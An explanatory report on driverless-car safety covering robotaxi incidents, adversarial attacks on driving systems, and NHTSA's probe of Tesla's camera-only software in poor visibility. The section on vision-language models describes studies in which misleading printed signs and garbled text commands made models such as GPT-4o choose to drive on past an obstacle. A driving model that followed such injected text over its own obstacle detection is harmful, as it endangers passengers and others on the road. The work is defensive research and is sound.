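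The agent's remark shows that Waymo had some way of detecting a routing problem during a trip, which the cars in the JackZebra experiment lacked. But a car circling a parking lot is easy for both the rider and the software to notice. It is less clear whether the same monitoring would detect a car driving normally to the wrong address.

At about 3:40 a.m. on 28 November 2025, a Waymo in Los Angeles carried a passenger through an intersection where police were making a high-risk arrest after chasing a stolen vehicle. Waymo said the car had come to a street blocked by police vehicles and turned into an area still open to traffic (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025, *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff*).

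In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancé were on Highway 101 near San Francisco when their Waymo drove through the cones of a construction zone and sped up. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that a highway patrol car followed them and someone shouted "Stop Waymo". The car left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood. Slade did not describe any way to stop the car himself, and he took an Uber home. Records show seven such cases on Bay Area roads on one day that month. Waymo recalled the software on almost 4,000 cars and restricted their use of freeways.

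*Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) lists wrong turns, sudden stops and crashes among the problems riders have experienced.

### Cars that riders could not safely leave

More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan at around 9 p.m. one day at the end of March 2026. Police blamed a "system malfunction". One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually opened the door and walked away.

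Other passengers stayed inside because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, where an unlocked door was of little use with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, so the usual measure of safety would not count this incident, although media reports said that several people needed rescuing. Baidu made no immediate comment.

A fault shared by a whole fleet also differs from one car's mistake because support staff who can help one stranded rider within minutes may not be able to help a hundred at once. This seems to have happened during the Wuhan outage, when the promise on the screen was not kept.

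### Riders trapped by people outside the car

Anyone willing to stand in the road can trap a robotaxi rider without using a computer, because the cars stop when a person stands close to them. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

Several incidents in San Francisco in 2024 involved riders. On 3 February, a man tried to cover the sensors of a Waymo with a couple inside. One of the couple, Robert Moreno, said that "some panic set in" (Pena, 2024, *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*). At about 1 a.m. on 5 July, a man blocked a Waymo with a passenger inside, shouted at it and banged on the bonnet. He later beat a bystander who had told him to let the car go, according to The Star's *Man brutally beats bystander after standoff with driverless car, US cops say* (2024).

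At the end of September 2024, Amina Green posted a video of two men standing in front of her Waymo and demanding her phone number. She asked them repeatedly to move. She told KQED that the car's screen displayed a message that help would come shortly. The men left after a few minutes, but the car still didn't move, so she pressed the support button. Staff asked whether she wanted the police. She said no, and the car drove on. Waymo called her again during the ride and hours later, and gave her at least one free trip.

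In January 2026, a man attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two companions. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and said he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. According to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), the passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo said it would not direct the car away while someone was standing close by, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. The passengers couldn't drive the car themselves, and getting out seemed more dangerous than staying. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. Police arrived soon afterwards.

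Waymo called the incident a "rare occurrence" and noted that its staff had stayed on the phone throughout. Fulop wants the company to intervene when someone threatens its riders. Waymo has reason to be cautious, since moving a car could injure a person beside it, and remote staff could mistake a harmless pedestrian for an attacker. But under this policy, the attack could end only when the attacker lost interest or the police arrived.

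Some riders still prefer to travel without a driver. When five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles in May 2025 and told him to open up, he stayed inside for about five minutes until they left. He told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that he felt safe inside and was reassured that the cameras were recording the men. He said a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Green also concluded that a Waymo felt safer than a ride-hailing car.

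For now, this is a more practical threat than route hijacking, because the men in these incidents only had to stand in front of a car.

### Riders who did not know, or could not decide

Riders can also lose control of the car once a trip is over. In spring 2026, Di Jin reached San Jose airport in a Waymo and pressed the button to open the boot. The car drove off with his suitcase. A taxi driver would probably have heard him shouting. Support told him the Waymo was already on its way to a depot and couldn't come back, as Jacobs reports in *That time when a Waymo robotaxi drove off with a passenger's luggage*. Jin flew without his clothes and work notes. Waymo first offered him two free rides to collect the suitcase and later waived the shipping fee.

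On 6 July 2026, Waymo alerted police in San Mateo, California, to two 15-year-olds who, police said, were drinking in one of its cars and shooting water beads into the street. Waymo then remotely forced the car into a parking lot, where officers detained the teenagers, according to Ding (2026), in *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo*. The police said that the teenagers "had every ability to exit the vehicle". But Stumpf, in *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids*, reports that the authorities worked with Waymo to trick them into staying by telling them that the car was "having issues".

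In an email to NPR, whose report Michigan Public (2026) carried, a police spokesperson called the detention "wholly appropriate" and said that the police had received a call about a firearm. Waymo did not answer Ding's question about whether it had told the teenagers that the car was pulling over. Waymo was able to override the trip while the riders were inside. Anyone who gained improper access to that function, such as a dishonest employee or an intruder in the company's systems, might be able to divert a car without deceiving its cameras.

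### Whether anyone has maliciously diverted a robotaxi

None of these incidents was a malicious diversion. Johns suspected a hack, but the only cause mentioned to him was a routing problem. The cars in the police standoff and the construction zone misjudged the road ahead. In San Mateo, the operator deliberately diverted the car to help the police. In the other incidents, hostile people held cars in place but didn't redirect them.

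Experiments have shown that an attacker can divert a vehicle. University of Texas researchers used false GPS signals to divert a yacht in 2013, Zeng and colleagues diverted their own car, and JackZebra diverted simulated driverless cars. None of these experiments took a commercial robotaxi to the wrong place with an unsuspecting rider inside.

The lack of a known case is only modest evidence that nobody has tried. A rider who didn't notice would have nothing to report, and one who got out at the wrong address would probably blame the software, with good reason given the cases above. The Los Angeles Times notes that robotaxi companies don't publish statistics on emergencies during rides, so outsiders have few figures to check for a pattern.

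## Attacks tested on complete and commercial driving systems

Fooling a vision model does not always endanger the car that uses it. The model may miss a stop sign in one image and find it in the next, or another part of the software may discard a bad steering prediction. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues showed that stickers on a stop sign could keep a vision model from detecting it. The stickers' success rate was 63.5 percent against the model they were designed for and 18.9 percent against other models, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024).

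### Road signs and four production cars

Wang and colleagues tested whether such attacks also work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four recent models, each with a camera that recognises road signs and a display that shows them to the driver. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both.

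The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a model, including the one from 2018. The cars' software is secret, so they designed the patterns on publicly available models and checked whether they also worked on the cars. They tested two versions of each attack on five pairings of a car with a sign, which gave 30 set-ups, and ran each one three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

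The cars displayed unaltered signs every time. They also displayed the altered sign every time in 28 of the 30 set-ups. In the other two, the same car missed the stop sign in all three runs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with the average of 51.6 percent that the original papers had reported against unfamiliar models. The earlier rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8 percent, failed on every car, while the 2018 method was one of the two that succeeded.

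Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate for any single set-up precisely. With three successes out of three, the true rate could be as low as 29 percent, and with three failures it could be as high as 71 percent. The overall pattern is more certain because 84 of the 90 runs failed. But the 6.7 percent success rate is an average over attacks and cars, so it isn't the chance that a particular car will miss an altered sign. An attacker who knows that a certain model is vulnerable needs only one pattern that works on it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving, which is compatible with most other systems resisting such attacks.

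### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues think memory may explain much of the gap between models and cars. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most, whereas these cars kept the sign and its location until they had passed it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work throughout the approach, while a fake sign only has to be detected once.

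But memory alone can't explain the results. The car that missed the stop signs had this kind of memory, and the one car without it resisted all six attacks. With only four cars tested, differences between their vision models could matter just as much.

The low speed also helped the cars by giving them more time to detect a sign. Over the last 50 metres, a car has about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph. If a single detection is enough for a car to respond, some attacks that failed on the roof might succeed in traffic.

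### From single frames to a whole encounter

Suppose that stickers cause a car's software to miss a stop sign in 90 percent of camera frames. If the sign is in view for four seconds and the camera records 20 frames a second, the software has 80 chances to detect it. The probability that the car misses the sign for the whole approach depends on how many detections the software needs to confirm a sign and on whether the errors are independent from frame to frame.

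If the car needs to detect the sign in only one frame and the errors are independent, the sign stays hidden with probability 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.02 percent. But successive frames look much alike, so the model will often repeat the same error. If all the frames within each second have the same outcome, the car has only four independent chances to detect the sign, and the probability that it stays hidden rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If all the frames in the entire approach have the same outcome, that probability is 90 percent.

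The software may also ignore brief detections to avoid false alarms. If it requires three detections in a row, the sign stays hidden in about 93 percent of approaches even when the errors are independent. By the same arithmetic, the software would usually ignore a fake sign that the model detects in only 10 percent of frames.

| Detections needed | How errors are related | Real sign stays hidden (hidden in 90% of frames) | Fake sign registers (detected in 10% of frames) |
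|---|---|---|---|
| One, then remembered | Independent in every frame | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| One, then remembered | Shared within each second | 66% | 34% |
| One, then remembered | Shared for the whole approach | 90% | 10% |
| Three in a row | Independent in every frame | 93% | 7% |

Wang and colleagues did a similar calculation with measured rates. They divided the approach to the sign into stretches and multiplied the success rates for hiding the sign in each one, which assumes the stretches are independent. The 2018 attack hid the sign from its intended model in 56.8 percent of frames on average, but the calculated rate per encounter was 6.6 percent. For a different method, the rate fell from 87.1 percent of frames to 45.1 percent of encounters. The rate for a fake sign made with that method rose from roughly 30 percent of frames to 87.6 percent of encounters.

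The low figure for the 2018 attack doesn't depend much on whether errors in different frames are independent. Between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, the stickers worked in only 10 percent of frames. If one correct detection is enough to defeat the attack, it can't succeed in more than 10 percent of encounters, however the errors are related.

However, a car at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop even under hard braking, so it could detect the sign at 8 metres and still run it. The calculation counts this as a failed attack. That makes sense if the car only displays the sign, but it understates the danger if the car has to stop by itself.

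### Steering errors that the rest of the software cancelled

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked complete driving agents and measured how the car moved. Each agent combines a learned model with the code that turns its predictions into steering and braking. The three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, came from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in the CARLA simulator, and drive from camera images without lidar. The attacker knows the internal workings of the vision model but not the rest of the software, and can't change an adversarial patch after placing it.

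Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. TCP drove on normally when the researchers used a patch of random noise instead, so an unusual object on the road was not enough to stop it. The researchers had switched off the simulator's realistic lighting on the patches, so the result doesn't show that the patches would work in sunlight. A needless stop can strand passengers in moving traffic, as the Wuhan outage did.

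The steering patches failed to change the car's course. The researchers tried to push it into the opposite lane on a straight road and to make it carry straight on at a right-hand bend. The patches changed the direction that the model predicted, but TCP and NEAT both compare the predicted path with the next satellite waypoint on the route. If the two differ too much, the code ignores the prediction and steers towards the waypoint.

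When the researchers disabled this rule, the patch made TCP leave its lane. NEAT still followed the road, probably because of its controller, and left its lane only when the researchers also inserted a false direction by hand. They calculate that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 percent of locations in the simulated town. The rule checks direction but not speed, which is presumably why it didn't prevent the stops.

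These results seem to conflict with JackZebra's success against TCP. The reason may be that JackZebra's display adapts to the car's movements, while Wong and colleagues' patches stay the same. The versions of TCP and the spacing of the waypoints may also have differed, and a waypoint far ahead barely constrains the car's current steering. Running JackZebra against TCP with and without the rule would show how much the rule matters.

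A rule of this kind is promising, but less so against an attacker who also forges satellite signals, as Zeng and colleagues did. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such rules caused driving errors when there was no attack.

### Attacks on cameras when the car also has lidar

Attacking only the cameras is a sensible way to find out how much lidar helps against deceptive images. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) did this in *AD²* with Transfuser and Interfuser, two agents that combine camera images with lidar, on a busy 1,130-metre route in CARLA.

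They simulated three disturbances of the camera images: blur, which sound waves can cause by disturbing an image stabiliser's sensors; coloured strips from electromagnetic interference; and small digital changes that make object detectors report things that aren't there. Unlike a patch, all three alter the whole image.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, hitting a pedestrian by 0.5 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60.

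Transfuser scored 100 without an attack. With blur in every frame, it scored 0.13, completed 65 percent of the route, had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. Interfuser's score fell from 74 to 1.5, and it completed only 9 percent of the route. When the blur affected one frame in eleven, or about two a second, Transfuser scored 36 and Interfuser 70.

The other results were erratic. Transfuser scored 13 when mild electromagnetic interference affected every fourth frame, but 100 when the interference was severe. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one, because in the undisturbed run it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The infraction counts suggest that the researchers did only one run per setting. If so, a drop from 100 to 60 could be due to a single collision that might have happened without the attack. The collapse of both agents under constant blur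 is much too large to explain this way.

Transfuser had 11 collisions even though its lidar measured distances correctly throughout. An extra sensor evidently protects a car only if the software gives it enough weight when the cameras fail. The study didn't test camera-only versions of the same agents, so it can't show how much lidar helped. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's generally smaller losses to a safety controller that limits its actions. That controller also made it drive too slowly to finish the route in normal conditions.

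### A detector for disturbed images

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that compares three overlapping camera views across two successive frames, because an attack may make the views disagree or change abruptly. Unlike image smoothing, the detector leaves the driving model's input unchanged. It takes 0.16 milliseconds per input on a workstation graphics card, which is negligible when new images arrive every 50 milliseconds.

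The detector classified all 4,450 test inputs correctly, including 1,780 without an attack. Even with no false alarms in those 1,780 inputs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.17 percent, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 inputs a second. A car could wait for several alarms in a row before stopping, but the study didn't test such a rule or what the car should do after an alarm.

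The test also used the same three kinds of attack as the training data, though on a different route. A detector that relies on inconsistency might miss a strange image on the back of a lead vehicle, because the image would look consistent across cameras and from one frame to the next. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

### Attacks that reach lidar as well

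An attacker may also target the lidar. Wong and colleagues point to earlier designs for physical objects that evade lidar or models that combine several sensors, and propose testing such objects against complete driving agents as future work. Such tests matter because a perception model may miss an object without the car hitting it, just as a steering model may predict a wrong turn that the car never makes.

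*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack, tested in the CARLA simulator, on lidar-equipped cars that exchange sensor data to build a shared picture of their surroundings. False data in this exchange made the targeted car brake for no reason on 9 of 12 roads and slowed it by an average of 11.7 km/h. In another test, shifting the apparent position of a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases, and in the worst case the car could no longer stop in time. The proposed defence detected the attack in all 22 runs.

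This attack shows that an attacker can deceive a car through its lidar. It didn't involve the cameras, so it doesn't show how a car would respond to false information from cameras and lidar at once. Extra sensors help most when an attacker can't corrupt them all at the same time and the software handles disagreement between them safely.

### Models that follow written instructions

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which process both images and text. These systems may cope better with unusual situations, such as a handwritten detour sign, but the same ability gives attackers a new way to influence them.

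In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in images for DriveLM, a system that chooses an action from a vision-language model's answers about the scene. They tested it with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL. In images that the researchers hadn't used to design the signs, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 82 percent of the time, up from 2 percent without a sign. InternVL already chose that action 33 percent of the time without a sign, and the signs raised its rate to 51 percent.

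They also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car. Another robot blocked the car's path, so the correct decision was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o chose to proceed in 4 percent of the photographs. This rose to 88 percent with a sign on the other robot and about 93 percent with a sign beside the path. InternVL's rate rose from 17 percent to 54 percent with a sign on the robot and 42 percent with one beside the path. One GPT-4o answer included a warning about a possible collision but still recommended going ahead because of the sign.

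Burbano and colleagues describe this as closed-loop hijacking, but their success rates count decisions about individual images, not how often the robot car hit the obstacle. A commercial car would process many images as it approached the obstacle and might have a separate emergency brake. Newer models could also respond differently from the two in the study. Still, the results are a reason not to let a written sign override obstacle detection. Driverless cars can't ignore all writing, though, because they have to obey temporary signs.

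*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) attacked NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models through their text commands rather than through signs, scrambling words or changing letters much as faulty speech recognition might garble a passenger's request. In closed-loop simulations of 50 driving scenes, up to 72 percent of these attacks changed the car's path and up to 62 percent changed the model's stated reasoning. An attack counted as changing the path if it pushed the car far enough off the reference path, beyond its error without the attack, for a sustained period. The 72 percent is therefore not a crash rate, although the researchers also report more collisions.

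The path and the stated reasoning often changed separately, so a model could give a sensible explanation while driving badly, or a strange one while driving normally. This is a reason for caution in using these explanations as evidence that a car is driving safely. Teymoorianfard and colleagues report that simple rules for filtering the text substantially reduced the problem.

### What each kind of trial can establish

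Closed-loop simulation is the best way to learn how an error spreads through a driving system. Researchers can crash the simulated car without hurting anyone and repeat the trial with one part disabled, as Wong and colleagues did with the waypoint rule. But they can't learn from simulation whether a real camera would capture the pattern well enough for the attack to work, or whether a commercial car has similar safeguards.

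Open-loop tests show less than closed-loop ones because the car can't act on its plans. In one test on recorded scenes, the rate at which the planner DiffusionDrive came dangerously close in time to a collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 percent with the patch from *Off the Rails*. This change in the plans is worrying, but a moving car might have corrected itself a moment later.

In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran planning models on an Audi Q8 as it drove through intersections. Their attacks shifted the end of the predicted path by up to about eight metres. The trial shows that the planning models are fragile, but it doesn't show that the attacks could make the car leave the road, because the predictions never reached the steering or brakes. The researchers also altered the numbers that describe the car's surroundings,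 so they didn't test whether anyone could cause the same errors through a camera.

A test track can fill this gap if the software drives the car. It adds real lenses, real braking distances and delays between sensing and acting, but allows far fewer runs. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each. They estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the daylight would change too much for a fair comparison. Good results on a sunny afternoon are also weak evidence of how an attack would perform in glare or fog, which can defeat cameras even without an attack.

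Tests on production cars give the best evidence of whether an attack works against a particular product, because they include hidden components that researchers can't reproduce, such as the memory of signs already detected. They seldom show why an attack works, and a software update can make the results out of date. The cars that Wang and colleagues tested also had human drivers and only had to display a sign. Showing that the same stickers endanger a robotaxi would require testing them on a robotaxi, which has to decide whether to stop.

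## The US investigation of Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Sun, fog and dust can blind a camera without any deliberate interference. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's camera-only Full Self-Driving software (FSD) performs in these conditions. The investigation covers the supervised version, but it also matters for driverless cars because the agency understands that Tesla developed its robotaxi system from the same software.

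### From four crashes to 3.2 million cars

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles after four crash reports, filed under a federal order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driving automation. In each crash, a Tesla had FSD engaged and had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The car killed a pedestrian in one crash, and another crash involved a reported injury.

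NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), sent to Tesla that November, defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear by itself, such as particles in the air or light shining into the camera. The definition generally excludes ordinary rain and darkness, because wipers and headlights deal with them.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The analysis covers all cars with the software, an estimated 3,203,754, but NHTSA has not found that they are all defective. According to its opening summary (2026), the agency had by then linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and planned to examine six more recent incidents.

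In 2024, the alleged defect was a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By 2026, it had also narrowed to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. This definition suits a supervised car, but a driverless car also has to respond to the reduced visibility.

### What degradation detection has to do

A camera still produces an image when something obscures its view. If fog hides a stationary car, an object detector may find nothing, just as it would on an empty road. Degradation detection has to distinguish these cases by recognising that the image no longer contains enough information, early enough for the driver or the vehicle to act. Tesla introduced its version of this detection in mid-2021, when it began to remove radar from its cars.

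NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, this function either didn't recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

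Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months later, and started work on an update the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though not necessarily prevented them. As of March 2026, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about both the original system and the updated one.

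Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had solved the problem of glare with "direct photon-counting". If this means working from raw sensor readings, it could plausibly recover detail that ordinary image processing throws away. It couldn't do much about fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens.

### Why there may have been more than nine crashes

NHTSA believes that Tesla may have under-reported such crashes for part of the period. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly. In a separate audit query, NHTSA (2025) examined why Tesla had submitted some crash reports late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

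If Tesla searched its records only for crashes in which the car had registered poor visibility, it would also miss the most important ones, in which degradation detection failed. NHTSA's 2024 definition included conditions that the car had detected or that customers had alleged. In July 2026, the agency added conditions identified in assessments after the crash, which should help if someone reviews the footage.

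Even a complete count of crashes wouldn't give a crash rate for poor visibility, because NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for mileage in fog or glare. Nine crashes could mean that the system usually works well in poor visibility, or that drivers seldom use it then.

### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). A company that doesn't answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

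NHTSA asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. It also asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. The agency could use these figures to check whether a car was driving too fast for the distance at which it could detect objects.

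NHTSA also asked about the "Vision Failsafe", the software that judges whether visibility is good enough. It asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of the software. For each version, it requested the number of correct detections, missed detections, false alarms and correct decisions that nothing was wrong, and the threshold at which the software reacts.

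A detector that looks accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose visibility is poor in one minute out of every 1,000, and a detector catches 95 percent of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1 percent of the clear ones. In a million minutes, it would raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more fog. NHTSA asked Tesla what trade-offs of this kind it had observed when it tried to reduce false braking.

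In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who isn't looking at the screen could easily miss a silent yellow message. The reason for the change isn't public, though Tesla may have wanted to annoy drivers less. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the reason and for any tests of how the change affected safety.

The agency also doubts that drivers understand their role. It listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including a claim that FSD Supervised "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each was accurate. In a 2025 email, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had objected to a feature that might encourage drowsy drivers to switch FSD on.

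The best-known question is about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the company had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. The agency requested the emails, meeting notes, test records and technical reports behind the document, and an explanation of how it relates to any design changes. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla had found radar useful, but it doesn't show in which situations, or whether the cameras have since improved enough to handle them.

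### Tesla's answers and the state of the case

After Tesla asked for more time, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight questions from 12 August to 23 September. These included the questions on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes. Tesla still had to answer the other 16 by 12 August.

The case appears to have still been open in early December 2026. Digital Trends described the engineering analysis in an overview that also covered an October crash. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), published on 5 December, also treated the case as current, but it carries a notice that AI generated it from public information. Neither reported a recall or a finding on the new material.

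Outsiders may never see much of that material. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covered its first reply in the investigation, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covered data on eight crash reports. In the later request, Tesla argued that disclosure would help competitors by revealing what its software can do and how it investigates incidents. In April 2026, a federal judge accepted a similar argument in a case brought by The Washington Post. The ruling allows crash narratives and software versions to stay confidential, but the judge was not persuaded that releasing data on the operational design domain would cause harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Without the narratives and versions, nobody outside Tesla and the agency can check whether an update would have changed the outcome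 of a particular crash, although competitors might learn something from such records.

### What changes without a driver

A driverless car has nobody to receive the alert, so it has to slow down or stop by itself, but it doesn't lose time waiting for a person to react.

A car's stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before it brakes and *a* its deceleration. The table assumes hard braking at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road. The driverless system takes half a second to detect a hazard and brake. The supervised system also takes half a second to alert the driver, who needs another 1.5 seconds to respond.

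| Speed | Driverless car brakes after 0.5 seconds | Alerted driver brakes after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 20 m | 40 m |
| 45 mph | 39 m | 69 m |
| 65 mph | 75 m | 118 m |

Suppose dust prevents the cameras from detecting a stationary car until it is 50 metres away. At 45 mph, the driverless car stops in time but the alerted driver doesn't. At 65 mph, both hit the stationary car, the driverless car at about 42 mph and the alerted driver before touching the brake.

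When visibility is poor, a driverless car has to slow down before it detects any obstacle. With a detection range of 50 metres and a delay of half a second, it can stop in time only at about 52 mph or less. If the software needs two seconds to confirm a faint shape in the dust, the limit falls to about 36 mph. Wet roads lower both figures. To keep the car within its limit, degradation detection has to supply the current detection range.

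A car needs about 86 metres to slow gently from 65 to 50 mph, which is feasible if it recognises a fog bank ahead. But a low sun can appear with little warning as the car rounds a bend, and the software must then either brake hard or continue with its cameras partly blinded.

A driverless car also has no human driver to notice what its cameras miss. An attentive driver may see brake lights through the glare and react without any alert. Remote assistants are a poor substitute because they rely largely on the same cameras and could hardly respond within two seconds.

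Stopping in a foggy lane is also dangerous, because drivers behind may not see the car. It is safer to slow down early and leave the road at a suitable place, or not to start the trip. In *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), sent shortly before Tesla launched its robotaxi service, NHTSA asked how the company would keep riders safe in poor visibility, whether it would treat fog at the start of a ride differently from fog that appears on the way, and how the cars would reach a minimal risk condition. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla later answered follow-up questions but requested confidentiality for the entire response, so no public version exists.

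False alarms also matter more in a driverless car, because each one could cause a needless slowdown or stop. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This is some reason to prefer a cautious detector. However, the drivers of those cars could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, which a robotaxi passenger can't do.

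### The dispute over camera-only cars

Waymo argues that better software can't fully make up for poor sensors. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov accepts that people drive with their eyes alone, and he considers cameras a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. But he says "weak sensing" makes safety gains level off "way too early", according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*.

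Radar has a physical advantage over cameras in the situations that NHTSA is investigating. Its radio waves pass through fog and dust far better than light does, and the sun doesn't dazzle it. Training can teach a model to recognise a faint outline in a camera image, but it can't recover a car that has left no trace there. Dolgov described a Waymo whose camera was blocked by a branch caught in the wipers. The car drove itself back to the depot using its other sensors.

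Tesla's strongest argument is that more sensors can make the decision harder. According to 试驾备忘录, Musk has repeatedly said that conflicting sensor data creates ambiguity, which is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. The article adds that Tesla developed a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some cars, then gave it up because it made the useful signal harder to separate from noise. Suppose a radar detects an obstacle where the camera shows a clear road. The software may brake for a metal sign above the carriageway if it relies on the radar, but the radar is useless if the software always relies on the camera.

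A badly combined pair of sensors can be worse than one. Suppose that in dust the camera and the radar each miss one stationary car in ten, and that their errors are independent. If a car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses only one in a hundred stationary cars, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both sensors. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, it has very few false alarms but misses 19 in a hundred, nearly twice as many as with the camera alone.

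But Tesla's argument doesn't rule out a good way to combine radar and cameras. The software could give radar more weight in fog and cameras more weight in clear air. It would have to recognise fog to do this, so it would still need degradation detection even with radar.

According to a report by the news site Electrek, relayed in 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), Musk conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would beat cameras alone, but insisted that no satisfactory radar was available. If the report is accurate, Tesla's camera-only position depended partly on the hardware available at the time, and better radar would weaken it.

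Waymo has the better case for driving at normal speeds in fog and dust. However, a camera-only car that reliably measures how far its cameras can see could still be safe if it slowed down or stopped when necessary. It would complete fewer trips in bad weather, which would hurt the business and inconvenience riders. According to 试驾备忘录, version 15 of Tesla's software, released in November 2026, adjusted how the car controls its speed in bad weather. The article cites a favourable report from an owner but no measurements.

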